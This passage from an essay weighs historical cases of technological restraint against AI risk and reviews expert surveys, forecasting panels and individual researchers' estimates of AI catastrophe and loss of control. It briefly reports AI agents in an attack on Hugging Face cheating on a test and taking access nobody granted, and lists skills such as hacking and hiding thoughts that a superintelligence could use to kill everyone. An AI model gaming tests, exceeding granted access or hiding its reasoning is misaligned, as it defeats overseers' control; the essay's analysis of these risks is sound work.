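| Nuclear weapons | 1939 | Hiroshima, 1945; Cuba, 1962 | Test ban, 1963; Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Low for the test ban, higher for giving up the bomb | Fallout, inspections | Not after a nuclear war |
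| Biological weapons | By 1925 | No single event | Convention, 1972, in force 1975 | Low for nuclear powers | Leaks and defectors | Not after a major epidemic |
| Heritable gene editing | 2015, for CRISPR | Edited twins, 2018 | Mostly national laws, such as China's in 2021 | Low for most families | Mostly by confession | Not for the children |

Governments usually acted slowly on warnings alone. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the test ban came 24 years after Szilard's first attempt at secrecy. Governments moved much faster after a frightening event. They agreed to the protocol 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, and to the test ban less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

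Even the faster pace could be too slow for AI. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 128-fold in 28 months. The ozone hole also revealed serious damage while people could still respond, decades before the worst would have happened. AI's nearest equivalent so far is the attack on Hugging Face, which has led mostly to voluntary promises.

Restraint was easier when there were few producers. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and one agency paid for most recombinant DNA research. AI currently shares this advantage, because few companies make frontier models or the most advanced chips. But breaches of limits on AI research would be hard to detect, because the research is easy to hide.

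The most consistent feature of the five cases is that people had an alternative. Biologists could use weakened bacteria, DuPont had new chemicals, and couples could screen embryos. The superpowers could test underground, and the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but cheated on the biological weapons ban, so an alternative isn't always enough. Yampolskiy recommends narrow AI systems for medicine or engineering, which might be an alternative to superintelligence. They would not satisfy a company or government that wants superintelligence to get ahead of everyone else.

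### The argument from restraint

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, uses cases like these to argue that technology can be stopped. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down or avoided, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and several kinds of medical research. She points out that countries with very different cultures often became cautious about the same things, sometimes without any treaty. For example, hardly any country pursues genetic enhancement of its people, although this might make the country more competitive.

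She also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. If something as valuable as penicillin could sit unused for 11 years through neglect, deliberate delay shouldn't be impossible.

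AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test. It looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The American decision on ozone probably fails this test, since the country expected to gain enormously from the limits. Geoengineering is a better fit, because large countries have so far not pursued it, although AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

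*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* concludes from such examples that what people call "inevitable" is a choice, not a physical law. This seems right, and it is a useful answer to the claim that nobody has ever stopped a technology. The essay also concedes that the comparisons are imperfect. The examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely in this case or would come soon enough.

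### Why AI may be harder to restrain

Critics answer that AI is far more profitable than most of the technologies on these lists. CFCs were not especially profitable for DuPont, which could hope to sell the replacements. Geoengineering may be worth trillions, but mainly by preventing damage around the world, which no company can charge for, whereas an AI company gets paid for its own models. Penicillin is a weak comparison for the same reason. Hardly anyone was working on it, while some of the world's richest companies are competing to build AI.

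AI is also easier to copy. A country that steals the design of a nuclear bomb still needs uranium, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Recombinant DNA was also fairly easy to copy, and everyone observed the moratorium, but it lasted about seven months and involved scientists who mostly knew one another and relied on the same funders. Szilard's failure in 1939 seems closer to the present situation. It also illustrates the common objection that a slowdown mainly holds back the most careful people, since Fermi withheld his results while the team in Paris published.

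The most serious difference is that a late response to AI may not be enough. The world survived a breach of the ozone treaty that lasted about four years and a secret Soviet weapons programme that lasted much longer. If one secret project could produce a superintelligence that nobody can control, catching most cheats eventually would not be enough. The limits would have to be in place before the harm, as they were for recombinant DNA, and hold against much stronger incentives to break them.

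Grace answers part of this by arguing that building advanced AI isn't profitable if it would probably kill the people who build it. She compares it to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because nobody wants to do it. Good information could then be enough to stop people from building it, but only if they believe the danger is very high. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and expects to become enormously rich otherwise may well take the chance, and could doom everyone else too.

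Her examples also show that too much caution can do harm. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban supports her claim that societies can hold back something valuable for decades.

### How much five cases can prove

Restraint succeeded in three of the five cases, counting recombinant DNA, ozone and gene editing as successes and both kinds of weapon as partial failures. Even if these were a random sample, five cases are so few that the true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 15% to 95%.

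These cases are not a random sample. They are famous, and writers choose them already knowing how they turned out. The bias could go either way. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked well, but they may never hear of technologies that were quietly abandoned early, so restraint could be more common than it looks.

A worse problem is that a complete failure would leave no historians to record it. Suppose that in nine out of ten worlds like ours, the Cold War had ended with a nuclear war that killed everyone. Historians in the tenth world would have the same encouraging record as we do. Near misses are more informative, because people survive to describe them. At the height of the Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above him, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The test ban that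 followed was a success, but the people who signed it were alive partly because of luck.

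## What experts and forecasters estimate

The odds of losing control of AI can't be calculated from history, so people often ask experts to estimate them. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, or does something comparably bad, range from about 0.1% to 70%. Much of that range reflects real disagreement, but some comes from differences in who answered, when, and what they were asked.

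### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran the best-known survey in autumn 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. The group emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of all 2,778 respondents.

AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. A smaller group, asked how likely people's inability to control future AI systems was to cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. The second median should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered the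 two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but if a change in wording can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

The dates depend even more on wording. AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. That later date was 48 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey.

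Some respondents also read Russell's description of the alignment problem. More than half called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. These answers are about the closest the survey comes to a forecast of whether the problem will be solved in time.

Researchers in newer surveys tend to be concerned. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers picked people from frontier companies and people who had published on recursive improvement, so the 80% figure does not represent AI researchers as a whole. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,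 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy people can support even if they think the risk is fairly low.

None of these results measures how likely researchers think it is that somebody will solve the control problem in time. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe give only a minimum for the chance of a late solution, because a late solution might not lead to catastrophe. For example, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at 10%, and thinks half of all late solutions would end that way, must put the chance of a late solution at 20%.

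### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute defines its questions more carefully and surveys the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events a year or so ahead. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

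If AI remains merely a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first frighten people into protecting themselves.

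The experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause one of those smaller disasters by 2050, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. If it happens, they think it is as likely to come after 2035 as before, so the chance by 2035 is only about 31%. That is good news, but it also means people can't count on a disaster to make governments act by then.

A superintelligence that took charge and left nearly everyone alive would not count as a catastrophe in this survey, although it would be a loss of control. So the chance of losing control could be much higher than these percentages, even if they are accurate.

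The panel also expects to have more than 20 years before highly capable AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all of their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100, most likely around 2050, while superforecasters put the date at 2047.

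Asking people to predict a panel's opinions can cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early report because of how it had framed such a question. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. She would correctly answer 20% to a question about the panel, even though she sees no chance of rapid progress.

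### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer.

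There are reasons to distrust both the experts and the superforecasters. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, often by assuming that things will carry on much as before. That assumption would mislead them badly if AI changed the world radically.

A later project gathered 22 people who disagreed about the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. They could think of hardly any near-term evidence that would settle the dispute, and they expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly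 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the 172 questions in its existential risk tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

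All four measures depended on how fast language models improved, so the results were closer to one surprise than four, and they don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no significant link between people's accuracy and their views of long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple prediction that the current trend would continue.

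### Scoring the dated forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026. If the 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, the forecast implied only about a 5% chance of this happening so soon.

Company leaders have made much bolder predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Musk as saying in late 2024 that he expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

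| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | 2022 | AI reached gold level in July 2025 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | 2024 | It wasn't |
| The 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* | 2025 | Progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| Millennium Prize problem by 2040: 60% | 2025 | AI solved one in September 2026 |
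| Tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | AI reached 3.1 hours by 8 May |

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project team scored its own predictions and found that progress had moved at 65% of the scenario's pace. By the summer of 2026, the team put the pace at 70% to 90%.

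Forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Over three months, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that cut accounts for about six of the 18 months by which his median moved.

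The automated coder is still some way from a system that nobody can control, and the team doesn't think it is too late. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

So far, AI has progressed faster than the expert panel predicted, much more slowly than Musk predicted, and moderately more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. That is a reason to give the panel's date of 2050 less weight. None of these forecasts covers control, so their errors are only weak evidence about it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters in another exercise had been about right on the benchmarks for 2025 but had overestimated how much the public would care about AI. That is a reason to be less confident that public alarm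 will slow the companies down.

The panel may also have underestimated how soon governments would act. Its median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. In June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued a directive against foreign nationals using two Anthropic models. The directive would have counted as such a restriction if Anthropic had not already released the models.

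### What individual researchers say

Several people who have worked on AI safety publicly gave their own estimates in September and October 2026. Klainerman (2026) collects three of them in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026) adds a fourth. The last column of the table shows the constant yearly risk that would produce each figure. The risk probably wouldn't stay constant, but assuming it does makes the estimates easier to compare.

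| Who | Chance that AI kills everyone | Over | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 33% |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | No period given | |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | One in three | 10 years | 4% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | 10 years | Over 1% |
| Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | 3% | To 2100 | 0.04% |
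| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | To 2100 | 0.005% |

Even the lowest of the four individual estimates implies a yearly risk about 200 times the median superforecaster's. Four years of AI progress explain some of the gap, but the people who gave these estimates also chose to speak publicly, so their views may not be representative.

Irving thinks a superintelligence would need just four kinds of skill to kill everyone, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He says these are very close to what companies deliberately train for. OpenAI's agents showed early forms of at least three of them in the attack on Hugging Face, so the list isn't far-fetched. But those agents were trying to cheat on a test, and having these skills wouldn't in itself give an AI a reason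 to kill everyone. Much of Irving's 50% estimate must therefore depend on what AI systems will want and how people respond.

Hubinger's worry is largely about how quickly AI is advancing, which he warned about in a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and isn't clearly on track to get one, is probably more informative than his estimate of "over 10%", because he leads that work and has every reason to want it to look good. The estimate is also only a lower limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%.

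Christiano is the only one of these people to speak directly about control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous, irreversible results. "Meaningful" could cover anything from 2% to 40%. Still, he has long made some of the best arguments for moderate optimism, so his warning is stronger evidence than the same warning from a lifelong pessimist.

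Amodei sounded more hopeful in January 2026, when he wrote that humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He and Williams could both be right, because Amodei assumes that people will be careful and Williams assumes that they won't regulate or slow down. When Turner gave his estimate, he likewise said, "It depends on what we do next."

### Sceptics of the whole question

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor an accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard these percentages as feelings expressed in numbers.

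This is a strong criticism of anyone who treats 10% as a measurement. But governments still have to decide what to do, and deciding to carry on as before also relies on a guess about the risk, though one that is harder to criticise because nobody has written it down.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a race to solve AI control before superintelligence arrives. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and factories adopt new technology slowly. They argue that an AI system's abilities don't automatically give it power, and that people can decide how much power to hand over. Control would then come from ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limited access, rather than from a single breakthrough.

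Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. AI did far worse on companies' real work than METR's chart suggested, and better isolation would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow an AI company that starts using its own models for research the day it finishes them, as OpenAI now does on a large scale. The agents in July also took access that nobody had decided to give them. Recursive self-improvement, if it happens, will probably happen inside a few companies, where the argument from slow adoption is weakest.

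Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta to build a different kind of AI, has long argued that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly. He also thinks that intelligent systems won't try to dominate anyone unless people build them to, and that engineers can give these systems objectives and guardrails that they can't break. He has compared early worries about AI control to worrying about the safety of jet airliners before the jet engine existed.

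A model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can evidently plan a long and difficult argument, so the claim about planning now looks wrong. LeCun could still be right that robots need something else. His comparison with jets holds only if engineers can learn from crashes, and MIRI denies that they could do so with superintelligence. A guardrail that a machine can't break is useful only if somebody can specify it correctly, and Russell thinks nobody can.

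Klainerman, a mathematician, makes the narrower objection that impressive results like those in mathematics don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He is right, which is why METR's study of Anthropic's research speed matters more than any single proof for estimating how much time is left.

### Why Russell's acquaintances are not a survey

Russell says that most of the people he talks to think the time left is already shorter than the time needed. He is describing people who want to talk to him, whereas researchers running a survey define a group, invite its members regardless of their opinions and ask them all the same question.

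Suppose only a fifth of AI researchers share this view, but they are five times as likely as other researchers to talk to him. Then 56% of the researchers he talks to will share it. He could therefore be reporting his conversations accurately even though four out of five researchers disagree.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large selection effects can be. Before an event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in that survey. The audience answered more than two years later and the wording differed slightly, but people who spend an evening on AI risk are surely more worried about it than most. Selection can also affect the AI Impacts survey, since 85% of the researchers it contacted didn't reply.

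A similar problem is that a few powerful people are drowning out a wide range of views, according to the organisers of another survey of AI researchers quoted in Tech Brew (2025). Some of those people lead AI companies, which raise money partly by promising that powerful AI is near. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously, and LeCun is building an alternative to the technology he criticises. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to their arguments than to their probability estimates.

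Experts who agree may also be relying on the same evidence. Irving, Hubinger, Christiano and Turner have worked in a small field, read much of the same research and seen the same reports about Hugging Face. If the errors of 25 experts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as the average of two independent experts. A fifth member of this group who said 30% would add very little information.

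### Deciding before the disputes are settled

Irving uses his 50% figure to express that several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and he doesn't want these disputes to take over urgent discussions.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify an estimate of 50%. Suppose AI kills everyone only if it becomes capable enough, wants something incompatible with human survival and gets past every human defence. If each of these is a coin flip, the risk is 12.5%. But if people survive only when three different things all go right, each with an even chance, the risk is 87.5%, and Irving could reasonably have ended up at either figure.

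His view of the disputes themselves is better supported. Some have been settled, such as whether language models could do original mathematics, which people still argued about a few years ago. Others, such as what a system much smarter than people would want, may stay open until such a system exists. The search for questions that would bring the 22 forecasters closer to agreement failed, which suggests that he is right about these open disputes.

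People who disagree about the risk of extinction can sometimes still agree on what to do. Suppose a one-year pause would cut that risk by a fifth. If the risk is 50%, the pause lowers it by ten percentage points and saves an average of 800 million lives. If the risk is 5%, the pause saves an average of 80 million, which is still a very strong reason to pause. At the sceptics' 0.12%, the average is about 2 million. Around 60 million people die every year, so if the pause delayed AI that could prevent even 4% of those deaths, the delay would cause more deaths than the pause prevented. People can therefore decide whether to pause without settling whether the risk is 5% or 50%, but they do need to settle whether it is closer to 0.12% or 5%.
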